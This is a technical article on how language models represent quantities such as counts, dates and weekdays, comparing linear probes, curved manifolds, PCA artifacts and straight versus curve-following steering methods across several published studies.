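In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average activations for each character count trace a curve through about six dimensions. A linear regression still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own would suggest a magnitude direction, but Gurnee and colleagues warn against inferring a line from the regression's success.

A half circle shows how both results can be true. If the values are spread evenly along it and each point is projected onto the diameter that joins the two ends, the projection increases from one end to the other, faster in the middle than near the ends. A straight line still fits it with an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. (The match with Haiku's figure is a coincidence, because Haiku's curve has more dimensions and its score includes errors on individual tokens.) A regression only tests whether position along some direction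 tracks the value, not how the activations vary in other directions.

This also weakens a common check for curvature, which is to see whether a nonlinear probe does better than a linear one. For places and dates in Llama 2, Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probes improved R² by less than 0.02. On a noiseless half circle, even a perfect nonlinear probe would improve R² by only 0.014. Regressions that predict birth years from the same family of models provide equally little evidence about shape.

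### Why a straight readout works on a curve

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such curves come from and why linear probes work on them. In text, how often two years appear near each other, compared with chance, depends mainly on the gap between them, so 1850 and 1860 are related in much the same way as 1900 and 1910. Word-embedding models, which are much simpler than transformers, give each word a vector and train the dot products between vectors to match these statistics. The similarity between the vectors for two years therefore also depends on the gap.

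In Wikipedia, this relationship weakens roughly exponentially as the gap grows. Let t be the value, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and let the similarity between two values be e^(−gap/ℓ), where a larger ℓ means a slower decline. With many evenly spaced values, the vectors trace the curve

v(t) = (a₁ sin k₁t, a₂ cos k₂t, a₃ sin k₃t, a₄ cos k₄t, …)

once each wave has an average of zero and a standard size. The multipliers are

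aₙ = √(2ℓ/(1 + ℓ²kₙ²))

The sine frequencies are the solutions of tan k = −ℓk, and the cosine frequencies are the solutions of tan k = k/(1 + ℓ(1 + ℓ)k²). Each coordinate is a principal component. Because aₙ shrinks as kₙ grows, the lowest-frequency waves account for the most variance.

The cosines take the same value at equal distances on either side of the middle. They can't distinguish early values from late ones, so a regression gives them no weight and builds its readout from the sines. When ℓ is very large, the sum it builds is

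t = 0.811 sin(πt/2) − 0.090 sin(3πt/2) + 0.032 sin(5πt/2) − …

The first term already rises from one end of the range to the other, and the later terms straighten it. The table applies Karkada and colleagues' formulas to four values of ℓ. The second column shows how far the slowest component keeps rising between the middle of the range and the end.

| ℓ | Slowest component peaks at | Its share of the variance | R² from it alone | R² from first three | R² from first five |
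|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63% | 26% | 0.873 | 0.968 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 77% | 45% | 0.953 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 89% | 55% | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Very large | 100% | 61% | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

When similarity declines slowly compared with the range, a curve's first component is therefore nearly a magnitude direction. At ℓ = 1, this component rises across the middle 77% of the range and falls back by about a tenth at the ends. At ℓ = 0.3, it falls back by 40%. Adding components moves the turning point outward. At ℓ = 1, the best readout from the first three components keeps rising until 88% of the way to the end.

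A closed loop, such as the months of the year, is harder to read this way because the readout has to jump from its highest value to its lowest where the loop closes. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe using the m slowest frequencies (each a sine and a cosine) can achieve

1 − R² ≤ 6/(π²m)

Six frequencies guarantee an R² of about 0.90, and doubling the number of frequencies halves the upper bound on the error. For an open curve, the formulas imply that each doubling eventually divides the error by about eight.

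To test the prediction, they took word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, trained linear probes on a random 60 of them, and tested the probes on the rest. They report that the training error fell at the rate given by the bound, although years don't form a loop. One possible reason it didn't fall faster is that the real curve isn't perfectly regular, with kinks at the years of the two world wars, for example. The error on the test years rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, the number of training years. With that many components, a probe can fit any set of labels, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

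The same curves appeared in the transformer Gemma 2 2B. This model reads years one digit at a time, and years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also had similar activations. A linear probe can read out the year despite this extra structure, just as it can despite the cosines.

Karkada and colleagues' theory covers words, and no word means "42 characters into the line", so it doesn't explain why Haiku's count is curved. But the derivation of the waves only requires that the similarity between the representations of two values depend on the gap between those values. This is roughly true of Haiku's counts, apart from the widening of the tuning curves, and it is enough to explain how a regression can succeed on them.

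The theory also shows that a curve can exist before a model has any computational use for it. Karkada and colleagues removed all information about how often the months appear near one another, and the months' embeddings still formed a circle. The order survived because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". A probe that finds the circle detects a property of the text that the model learned, but only an intervention can show whether the model relies on it.

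### A small first component doesn't mean a broken code

Confusing the readout with the shape can also lead researchers to reject a smooth code. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) tested text-embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI on numbers written with up to 20 decimal places. For numbers between 0 and 1, linear regressions had an R² of at least 0.96, but the first principal component explained only 3% to 29% of the variance. Davies and colleagues argue that a continuous representation of a single number should put all its variance in one component, and they treat the variance in other components as noise.

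That criterion tests for a straight line, which is a much stronger requirement than continuity. The curves in the table above are smooth and noiseless, yet the first component holds only 26% of the variance when ℓ is 0.3. It never holds more than about 61%, even when it predicts the value almost perfectly. The lowest shares in Davies and colleagues' results probably reflect a lot of variation unrelated to size, such as differences in the digits, but we can't tell that variation from a curve using the share alone.

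The results for negative numbers are more informative. When the set included both positive and negative integers, the first component mostly encoded the sign, which departs from a single number line. A regression with a good R² wouldn't have revealed this.

### Phantom waves and horseshoes

Principal component analysis (PCA) can also lead researchers to see structure that isn't in the data. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's demonstration that PCA produces oscillating components from smooth signals that are shifted in time or space, even when the signals themselves don't oscillate. They warn that plotting these components against each other often produces shapes that look meaningful.

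In Karkada and colleagues' formula, the similarity e^(−gap/ℓ) only falls as the gap grows and has no repeating pattern, yet all its components are waves. For smooth data, the direction with the most variance is a slow change across the whole range. The next component has to be uncorrelated with the first, so it rises and falls once, and each later component has to change direction more often.

Ecologists have known about a version of this problem for decades. When they compare sites along a gradient, such as soil acidity, by the species that live there, the sites form an arch or horseshoe in a PCA plot instead of a line. Morton, Toran and colleagues (2017), in *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses*, reproduced the effect with an artificial table in which each sample contained ten species and each new sample lost one and gained another. The table is a place code, with samples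 as values and species as features. Once two samples have no species in common, moving them further apart on the gradient no longer increases the distance between them.

Many ecologists had treated the horseshoe as a flaw in the method and used techniques to straighten it. Morton and colleagues argue that it reflects something real, because the samples don't lie on a line in the original space either. When they replaced the usual distance with one that keeps growing along the gradient, the horseshoe disappeared. However, they used the known order of the samples to construct the new distance, so they partly assumed the line they recovered.

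Their explanation works for a horseshoe whose ends bend inward, but an arch can form even when distances don't level off. In a thermometer code, distances keep growing with the square root of the gap between values. The code's first component rises throughout, as in the last row of the table, and its second rises and then falls, so plotting the second against the first gives an arch. Inward-bending ends are therefore a better sign of a place code than the arch itself.

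The bend is real in all these cases, but the period of the waves may depend more on the range a researcher chose than on the model. This could explain why T-Tech's work on open models found a fitted period of about 155 in the curve for character counts on 150-character lines. With ℓ = 1, Karkada and colleagues' formulas give the first component a period of about 232 characters and the second about 143, although nothing repeats. A single period fitted to both would probably fall between them, as 155 does. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and T-Tech hasn't tested it.

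A first test could reuse the existing text and repeat the analysis on only the first 80 counts. If the activations follow a circle with a period of 155, this should give about half of the same circle. If the period comes from the choice of range, the new components should have a fitted period of roughly 80.

Rewrapping the text at 80 characters would answer a different question, whether the model counts characters or tracks the fraction of the line it has used. A shorter period wouldn't settle this, because PCA could also have adapted to the shorter range, but comparing activations directly would. If the model counts characters, its activations at character 40 of an 80-character line should resemble those at character 40 of a 150-character line. If it tracks the fraction, they should be closer to those at character 75.

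This objection mostly does not apply to the circles that GPT-J uses for written numbers. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 are much shorter than the range studied, 0 to 99, and their waves are stronger than those at nearby frequencies, whereas phantom waves get steadily weaker as their frequency rises. The period of 100 is more doubtful because it matches the full range.

### Removing the best direction

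If a model stores a value only along a magnitude direction, deleting that direction should leave a probe unable to recover the value. If the model stores the value along a curve, much of the information remains after one direction is deleted. On the half circle, for example, deleting the direction along the diameter leaves each point's height above the diameter, which still shows how far the value is from the middle.

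A second linear regression would not detect this, because the height rises and then falls as the value grows. The regression would have an R² of zero, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the code had only one dimension. A nonlinear probe would detect the remaining information, but it still couldn't distinguish a count of 30 from a count of 121, because both have the same height.

A researcher who deletes the wrong direction can make the opposite error. A regression often reads from a different direction than the one along which the value moves the activation. Suppose the value moves the activation along u, and an unrelated feature adds equal amounts of noise along u and a perpendicular direction p. The best readout is u − p, because the noise cancels. Deleting u − p leaves some of the variation along u, so the value is still recoverable even though it had only one direction. Deleting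 the direction along which the average activation moves as the value changes avoids this problem.

Any information a probe can still read after the deletion may also come from a different quantity. For instance, the number of tokens since the last line break is a good predictor of the number of characters. If a model stored the character count along a perfectly straight line and the token count elsewhere, a probe could still recover the approximate character count after that line was deleted.

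### Whether distances add up

If the activations for three values a < b < c lie in order on a straight line, the distance from the activation for a to the activation for c equals the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. This holds however the values are spaced along the line. It is therefore a better test of straightness than plotting distance against the difference in value, because on a logarithmic scale that plot flattens even when the line is straight.

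On a curve, the direct distance is shorter than the sum. The same distances determine whether a direction learned from one part of the range works on the next:

(v(b) − v(a))·(v(c) − v(b)) = ½(D² − D₁² − D₂²)

Here D is the distance from a to c, and D₁ and D₂ are the lengths of the two steps. If the result is positive, a probe that learned to place b above a will also place c above b. If it is zero, the probe can't order b and c, and if it is negative, the probe will reverse them. The table uses counts of 38, 53 and 68 and the three codes from the running example, with the first step as the unit of distance.

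| Code | Distance from 38 to 68 | Cosine between the two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude direction, g(x) = x | 2 | 1 |
| Thermometer code | 1.41 | 0 |
| Place code, ten features | 1.20 | −0.28 |

The place code gives a negative result because the feature that peaks at 53 grows during the first step and shrinks during the second. Neither of the other codes can produce a reversal, at least when the thermometer code's features are perpendicular. A reversal is therefore stronger evidence for a place code than a failure to transfer is.

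The test has to cover enough of the range, because distances level off only at larger separations when tuning is wide. If a researcher tests only a few neighbouring values of a widely tuned place code, the distances may nearly add up.

Errors in the averages can make a straight line look curved. Each average comes from a limited number of texts, and its error adds about the same amount to the squared distance between any two values. This makes close values look too far apart and flattens the profile. Researchers can correct for this by estimating each difference twice, from separate sets of texts, and taking the dot product of the two estimates, since independent errors cancel on average. Normalisation also bends a line into an arc, so the result depends on whether the researcher measures the activations before or after it.

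Noise can also be larger in some directions than in others. In this case, Kriegeskorte and Wei recommend the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences along noisy directions and reflects how easily an ideal observer could tell two values apart. It rescales the space linearly, so a straight line stays straight, but distances along a curve can level off faster or slower.

### Whether a probe transfers to another range

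Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested transfer on a quantity that a model infers rather than reads directly. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. They varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, kept the standard deviation at 100, and recorded the activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number.

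The activations for the nine means lay along a smooth curve. A probe that chose among the nine was right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. Its weight vectors changed gradually with the mean, and the researchers could estimate the vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without retraining.

Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe at the first layer to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350, then applied it to other neighbouring pairs, such as 400 and 450. The probe worked on pairs close to the training pair, but its accuracy fell for pairs further along the range. The researchers take this as evidence that the representation is curved and that no single direction separates neighbouring values across the whole range.

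That conclusion depends on the probe's threshold. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 puts its threshold near 325. If the threshold stays there, the probe will classify both 400 and 450 as "high" and get 50% accuracy, even if the values lie on a straight line. To test for curvature, a researcher has to move the threshold for each new pair, or measure only whether the larger mean gets the higher score.

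A probe's failure to transfer also doesn't rule out a magnitude direction elsewhere in the same representation. If counts from 1 to 150 lie along a half circle, a probe could learn the curve's direction near 20. Because the curve turns, the probe's output would rise only about half as fast with count at 70 as at 20. It would barely change near 95, and beyond that it would fall as the count rose. Yet a regression trained on all 150 counts would find the diameter, a single direction that predicts count across the whole range with an R² of 0.986.

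Sarfati and colleagues similarly distinguish how a model encodes a value from how a probe can read it. The similarities between their probe's weight vectors describe the directions useful for readout, but the activations themselves may be arranged differently. The task may also favour a place code near the output, because a model that predicts a bell-shaped distribution over 1,000 number tokens has to raise the scores of a different group of tokens for each mean, as a place code does. This output requirement explains less about the first layer, where the transfer test took place.

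### Fitting competing shapes

All these tests start from a straight line and look for departures from it. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare several shapes directly. For each candidate, the researcher specifies the ideal distance d between any two values. For a line, this is the difference between them. For a half circle, with values scaled from 0 to 1, it is

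d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π|yᵢ − yⱼ|/2)

For separate clusters, it is 1 for any two different values. The method then looks for a linear projection W of the activations hᵢ, usually into three dimensions, that minimises

Σ (‖W(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

The sum runs over all pairs. Finally, the stress S measures the fit on new activations. It is the total squared error in the distances divided by the sum of the squared ideal distances, so lower stress means a better fit.

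Tiblias and colleagues compared how well seven shapes fit the activations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on prompts about time. Calendar dates fitted a circle best, durations fitted a logarithmic line, and historical events from 1900 to 2000 fitted a half circle. The shape also depended on the question. When the prompt asked who was born in summer instead of who was oldest, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters by season. A probe's result therefore applies to a particular token and task, and the same model may represent the same date differently at another token or in another task.

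The half circle agrees well with Karkada and colleagues' account of years, but the method can barely distinguish it from a line. A straight line can match all the distances on a half circle with a stress of about 0.01. In the instruction-tuned models, the best fit for historical events had a stress of roughly 0.07 to 0.14 (if the reported logarithms are natural), so the difference between the shapes is small compared with the remaining error. In the versions without instruction tuning, the best shape for the same events was a half circle in Qwen, a loop in Llama and a logarithmic line in Gemma, but these models answered almost none of the questions correctly.

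Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for different shapes are often close, and they use repeated resampling to choose the best one. This shows that a small advantage is stable, but not that it is large enough to matter. They also fitted the method to shuffled labels, which gave much worse scores. Shuffling destroys the order of the values, so this control shows that the order is real but can't distinguish one ordered shape from another.

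A good score for a line is especially weak evidence, because if the activations lie on a curve that contains a magnitude direction, W can project onto that direction and discard the dimensions in which the curve bends. The researchers say that the logarithmic fit may also have come from their choice of durations, which were spaced logarithmically.

The method also finds only shapes that someone has proposed. In a typical place code, distance grows at first and then levels off. None of the seven candidates has this profile, although the clusters come close to its extreme form. Such a profile would be easy to add because the method accepts any distance function, but fitting a place code with narrow tuning would take more than three dimensions.

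Tiblias and colleagues tested whether a model uses the subspace they found. They added noise to just two dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B's activations for dates, and its answers became less accurate. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This supports the claim that the dates are concentrated in a few important dimensions, but noise would do similar damage whether the dates lay along a line, a half circle or a circle.

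### A separate probe for each value

Another approach is to replace the regression with a classifier that has a separate weight vector for each value. Gurnee and colleagues trained one to choose among Haiku's 150 character counts, and Sarfati and colleagues' nine-way probe works in the same way. It may seem that a classifier like this could succeed only if each value had its own direction, but it can also work on a magnitude direction. Suppose the activation is simply x, and the classifier's score for each possible count c is

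cx − c²/2

For an activation of 42, the scores for 41, 42 and 43 are 881.5, 882 and 881.5, so the classifier picks the right count. All 150 weight vectors lie along the same line, and the classes differ only in the length of their vector and the constant added to their score. High accuracy therefore shows that the values are well separated, but not what shape the code has.

The probes' weight vectors are more informative than their accuracy. If the counts lay on a straight line with equal noise in every direction, the weight vectors should all lie along one axis after subtracting their average. For Haiku's counts, six components are needed to capture 82% of the weight vectors' variance, and the similarity between two vectors falls and then rises again as their counts get further apart. Gurnee and colleagues also plotted each probe's average response against the true count and found a broad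 peak that widened for larger counts, with a fainter rise on either side. A regression would not have shown any of this, because it fits only one direction. But the weights also depend on the noise and on any penalty used in training, so they can't replace a direct look at the average activations for each count.

A detector for a single range of values, such as counts between 35 and 55, gives a sharper test. It has one weight vector and one threshold. It can't work if the values lie along a straight path, because any threshold that includes 45 also includes everything on one side of it. If the detector works on new text, the path must therefore bend. A half circle bends enough, since a straight cut can separate any stretch of it from the rest.

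Even this test can't identify a place code, because a thermometer code also passes it, through the difference between two of its features. Distances or reversed transfer can help distinguish the two. A failed test is also hard to interpret, because the curve may bend too gently for the detector to pick out a narrow range through the noise.

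## Steering: adding a vector against moving along the curve

Unlike probing, steering changes a model's activations, so a researcher has to decide where to move them. Researchers usually average the activations for two groups of examples, subtract one average from the other, and add some multiple of the difference while the model runs. Adding the whole difference moves an activation from one average to the other however the model encodes the quantity, but adding half of it produces the value in between only if the activations for those values lie on a line.

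### Half a step in each code

The running example includes counts of 38 and 98. On a magnitude direction with g(x) = x, their vectors differ by 60u, and adding half of that to v(38) gives v(68). Adding the same 30u to the vector for any other count raises that count by 30. On a logarithmic scale, adding half the difference to v(38) gives roughly v(61), and adding the same vector multiplies any other count by about 1.6. On both scales, adding a larger multiple of u gives a larger value. Heinzerling and Inui relied on this when they moved a model's answers about birth years up and down.

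In the thermometer code, 38 and 98 differ in 60 features. Adding half the difference to the code for 38 turns each of these features on at half strength. A later layer that sums all the features gets the right total for 68, but a layer that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each feature separately would jump straight from 38 to 98 as the fraction added passed one half.

In the ten-feature place code, adding half the difference leaves the features that peak at 38 and 98 both at 0.5, while the feature that peaks at 68 stays at about 0.001. This mixes two distant counts. Turning up a single feature doesn't work either, because the features for the old count stay on. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is why steering with individual features from a sparse autoencoder is often brittle. Each feature covers one stretch of the curve, and pushing the activation along that feature's direction takes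 it off the curve.

Adding the full difference between the average activations for two values moves from one point on the curve to another. Gurnee and colleagues used such a difference to replace Haiku's character count, and the result landed on the curve. A straight vector may miss the curve when a researcher adds only part of it, pushes past the target, or reuses it from another starting value.

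### The chord across a circle

Suppose two values lie on a circle of radius R, separated by an angle φ. A straight push from one to the other follows the chord between them, and the norm of its midpoint is

½‖v(a) + v(b)‖ = R cos(φ/2)

The midpoint of a straight line between two values on a circle lies in the right direction from the centre, but too close to it. On a circle of weekdays, neighbouring days are 51° apart, and the midpoint between them is at 90% of the radius. The midpoint between Monday and Wednesday is at 62%, and the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is at only 22%. On a circle of months, the midpoint between January and July is the centre, which is equally far from every month.

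Progress along the chord is also uneven. Between Monday and Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday are each the nearest day for just 14% of the chord, compared with a third of the arc. A researcher who increases the push in equal steps would see Monday for many steps, Tuesday and Wednesday for only a few, and then Thursday.

The short norm weakens the value because later layers read it with dot products. Suppose a layer multiplies each day's dot product with the activation by eight, then applies a softmax. With R = 1, the point on the arc halfway between Monday and Thursday gives Tuesday and Wednesday about 50% each. The midpoint of the chord gives them 36% each and Monday and Thursday 11% each. Normalisation would restore the length if the weekday were the only thing in the residual stream, but the weekday is usually a small part of it.

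The midpoint between two value vectors can represent the middle value weakly or a mixture of the two end values, depending on how quickly similarity falls with distance. If all the vectors have length one and the similarity s depends only on the gap, then the midpoint's dot product is s(gap/2) with the middle value and (1 + s(gap))/2 with either end. On a single circle the middle value always scores higher, so the midpoint represents the correct value, but weakly. With narrow tuning and a large gap, both s(gap/2) and s(gap) are near zero, so the midpoint's dot product is about 0.5 with either end and about 0 with the middle value. For the ten-feature code, the ends begin to score higher at a gap of roughly 25 counts.

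### When a straight step is safe

Short steps do little harm, because a chord that spans a tenth of a full turn stays at least 95% of the radius away from the circle's centre. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

Pushing past the target is less safe. On a circle, adding a multiple of the vector from a to b can't turn the activation more than 90° + φ/2 from its starting angle. Larger multiples mostly make the activation longer, which can disturb anything else that reads from those dimensions.

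Reusing a vector at different points on the curve is even riskier. If a small vector moves the value forward at one point on a circle, its effect at an angle θ further round is proportional to cos θ. A quarter turn away, it changes only the length of the activation, and half a turn away, it moves the value backward. Reuse is safer on a half circle, because adding a vector along the diameter raises the value almost everywhere.

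### Following the curve

To follow the curve, a researcher first averages the activations for each value at one layer and token position, then fits a smooth curve c(x) through the averages, which also gives points for the values in between. To change the value from x to y, the researcher subtracts c(x) from the activation and adds c(y), as Gurnee and colleagues did with Haiku's count. This leaves everything else in the activation unchanged, including how this text differs from the average for x. A common variant replaces the activation's whole projection onto the curve's subspace with c(y). It doesn't require knowing x, but it erases those differences within the subspace. To move gradually, the researcher increases y in small steps.

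In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared this method with straight steering in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts were simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They grouped activations from layer 28 by the correct answer, reduced them to 64 principal components, and fitted a cubic spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces) through the group averages. For each pair of values, they tested 50 points along the spline and 50 along the straight line, and averaged the model's outputs over 16 prompts.

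Along the spline, probability moved from each value to its neighbour. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that weren't adjacent, and near the middle, words unrelated to the question sometimes became more likely than any single answer. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the model's average output distributions without steering. They then measured how far the steered outputs were from this curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance between two distributions p and q:

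d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The table gives the total along the path, averaged over pairs of values. A lower total means the outputs stayed closer to those the model produces naturally.

| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Spline through the averages | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |

The spline scores better partly by construction, since both curves pass through averages for the same values in the same order. A second experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, without requiring them to lie on the spline. The activations they found were closer to the spline than the straight line was, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. So the path that produces natural outputs is curved, although for ages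 it matches the spline only loosely.

Because layer 28 is close to the end of the network and the answers are the values themselves, the curve may largely reflect how the model chooses between answer tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested quantities the model uses at an intermediate step, such as the character count Haiku uses to decide where to end a line.

### A grid and a car in a valley

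Wurgaft and colleagues also tried quantities with two coordinates. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave a language model a long random walk over the grid, from which it learned which words were neighbours. They fitted a surface instead of a curve, and moving along one coordinate of that surface changed the model's horizontal position on the grid while leaving its vertical position nearly unchanged. Steering in a straight line again made the model jump between the endpoints.

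Their last test used a small recurrent network, not a transformer. The network predicts the next video frame in Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car must build up speed to escape a valley. The researchers moved the network's encoding of the car's position from −0.4 to 0.4 in 20 steps, both along the curve and along a straight line. The decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill when the encoding followed the curve. On the straight line, the car blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the endpoint.

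In this network the curve folds back, so positions near the left wall and near the goal have similar encodings. Straight-line distance between encodings therefore has a correlation of only 0.06 with distance in the output, compared with 0.99 for distance along the curve. However, the researchers calculated this "output", a distribution over positions, from the encoding itself, by measuring its distance to each position's average encoding. This makes a high correlation along the curve almost inevitable. The decoded frames are better evidence because the network produced them.

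### Steering an inferred mean

Sarfati and colleagues compared the two methods on the mean that Llama 3.2 1B infers from a list of random numbers. They started with activations for a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and moved them towards the average activation for a mean of 700. Adding a vector at the last layer made the model's predictions spread much too widely by the time their mean reached 500. Moving along a spline through the average activations raised the mean while keeping the standard deviation close to 100.

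This widening isn't inevitable. Under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of a number n is

nμ/σ² − n²/(2σ²)

plus a constant that is the same for every n and so doesn't affect the prediction. The expression is linear in μ. If the last layer's scores followed it exactly, and normalisation changed nothing, a straight push halfway from 300 to 700 would give a perfect prediction for 500. An exact code would therefore need only a magnitude direction at this layer, even though a different group of numbers is most likely at each mean.

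The widening may occur because the model's scores level off for numbers far from the mean. For example, if no score fell more than 4 below the highest, the halfway point would make 300, 500 and 700 equally likely. This would be the same kind of mixture as in the place code, where the two ends stay active and the middle never exceeds them.

The model can also produce wide predictions without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched to a mean of 700, its predictions widened at first and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. The model has a state that represents uncertainty about which mean applies. Straight steering may be a reasonable way to produce that uncertainty, though it is a poor way to produce a narrow prediction centered on 500.

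Following a curve also worked less well when the researchers built it from their probes' weight vectors instead of the activations. The standard deviation then stayed steady only for means between about 300 and 500. Directions useful for readout don't necessarily lead to activations the model normally produces.

### Learning the geometry without labels

The spline method needs a label for every activation, the order of the values, and a choice of whether to join the curve's ends. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, replaced these with a learned measure of distance. They trained a small network to map activations into a space where the distance between two points matches the difference between the model's output distributions. Steering then follows the shortest path under this distance. This method still needs a list of the possible answers, such as the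 seven days, but not the right answer to each prompt.

They tested it on the same four tasks in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, along with straight steering and the labelled spline. The first three rows of the table give the distance from natural outputs. These distances are on a different scale from those in the original study, so they can only be compared within the table. The last two rows give the probability of the target answer at the end of the path. This probability is the same for the line and the spline because they share endpoints.

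| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Distance, labelled spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Distance, learned path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Target probability, line and spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Target probability, learned path | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

Here the labelled spline was no more natural than the straight line, except for letters, where it was slightly more natural. Neither path had much effect on the model. At the end of the path, the target was the most likely next token for only 29% of weekday pairs and 42% of letter pairs. Oozeer and colleagues attribute this to the restriction to 64 principal components, which leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. But Wurgaft and colleagues also used 64 components and saw clear transitions, so something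 else must differ between the studies, perhaps the model version or the prompts.

The distance measure is also easy to misread, because a path that never moves the model away from its natural outputs gets an excellent score. When the quantity was age, the spline scored worse than the straight line, yet it took the model through 95% of the ages between the endpoints. The learned path reached its target far more decisively but visited only 14% of those ages. Researchers hope to avoid skipping values this way by following a curve.

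The learned path's success is hard to attribute to geometry, because the path replaced all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, whereas the other two methods replaced 64. When Oozeer and colleagues trained similar networks on the 64-dimensional activations, none steered better than the straight line. The natural control would be a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, which they leave to later work.

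### Curved steering for behaviour

Most steering targets traits such as sadness or a tendency to seek power, which have no agreed scale. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) presents a curved method for this case that needs only two groups of examples. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which finds principal components among the activation's coordinates and their products. The method maps an activation into the space of these components, adds a vector there, and converts the result back approximately, which produces a curved step in the original space. It then restores the part of the original activation that the mapping lost.

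On artificial data, the benefit of steering along the curve depended on curvature. Raval and colleagues placed two groups of points on spheres of different sizes in 512 dimensions. Both methods performed similarly on large, nearly flat spheres, but on the smallest spheres, straight steering ended up about three times as far from the data as steering along the curve.

Results from real models were more mixed. The researchers steered Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini on eight traits each. The curved method had the larger effect in ten of the sixteen comparisons, the straight vector had the larger effect in five, and one was a tie. In Llama, for instance, the curved method raised power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight vector. In some comparisons the straight vector was ahead by a wide margin. It raised a rudeness score in Llama by 85.7 points out of 100,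 compared with 26.1 for the curved method.

Raval and colleagues also report that the activations are curved, citing a difference between path lengths along a learned surface and straight-line distances. But they measured the path lengths in activation space and the straight-line distances in an autoencoder's compressed coordinates. Stretching those coordinates would change the ratio of the two lengths without affecting the activations, so the ratio isn't good evidence of curvature.

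In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tested paths between personas instead of single traits. They linked about 2,000 personas into a network, connecting each to the most similar ones, and steered along the shortest route through it. Steering this way produced more coherent intermediate personas than steering in a straight line, mainly where the route was much longer than the direct distance. The methods were equivalent where the two lengths were about equal, as the chord calculation would suggest.

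### What a straight vector can do

A straight vector needs only two groups of examples and one addition, while the kernel method needs thousands of examples and extra computation for every token. For many concepts, the vector is enough. *MetaSteer* (2026) measured how well a single direction captures each of a range of concepts in six models, and reports good results for broad changes, such as switching the language or the output format. The fit was worse for how a text develops or frames an argument, where the right change depends on the context.

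*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also gives evidence that small pushes behave as a linear model predicts. The prediction assumes that only the part of a push along the difference between the two averages affects behaviour. In all six cases, predicted and measured effects had a correlation of at least 0.91 across 14 directions. The prediction was too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where pushing at right angles to the difference also helped. This agreement doesn't show that the representation is straight, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance.

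### Predicting when a vector will fail

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the activations used to build a steering vector that the vector would be unreliable. He studied Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, he built the vector by averaging the differences between 250 pairs of activations, one for the answer that matched the behaviour and one for the answer that didn't. Adding the vector to the model's activations on new questions moved answers toward the behaviour on average, but it moved about a third of them away from it. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

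Vectors worked better when the individual differences pointed the same way. Braun measured this as the average cosine similarity between each difference and the final vector. Vectors also worked better when the two groups were well separated along the steering direction. He measured separation as

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m and s are each group's mean and standard deviation along that direction. Both measures were significantly correlated with the size of the effect and with the share of answers that moved the wrong way. Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions, but they worked about equally well overall, and mostly on the same behaviours.

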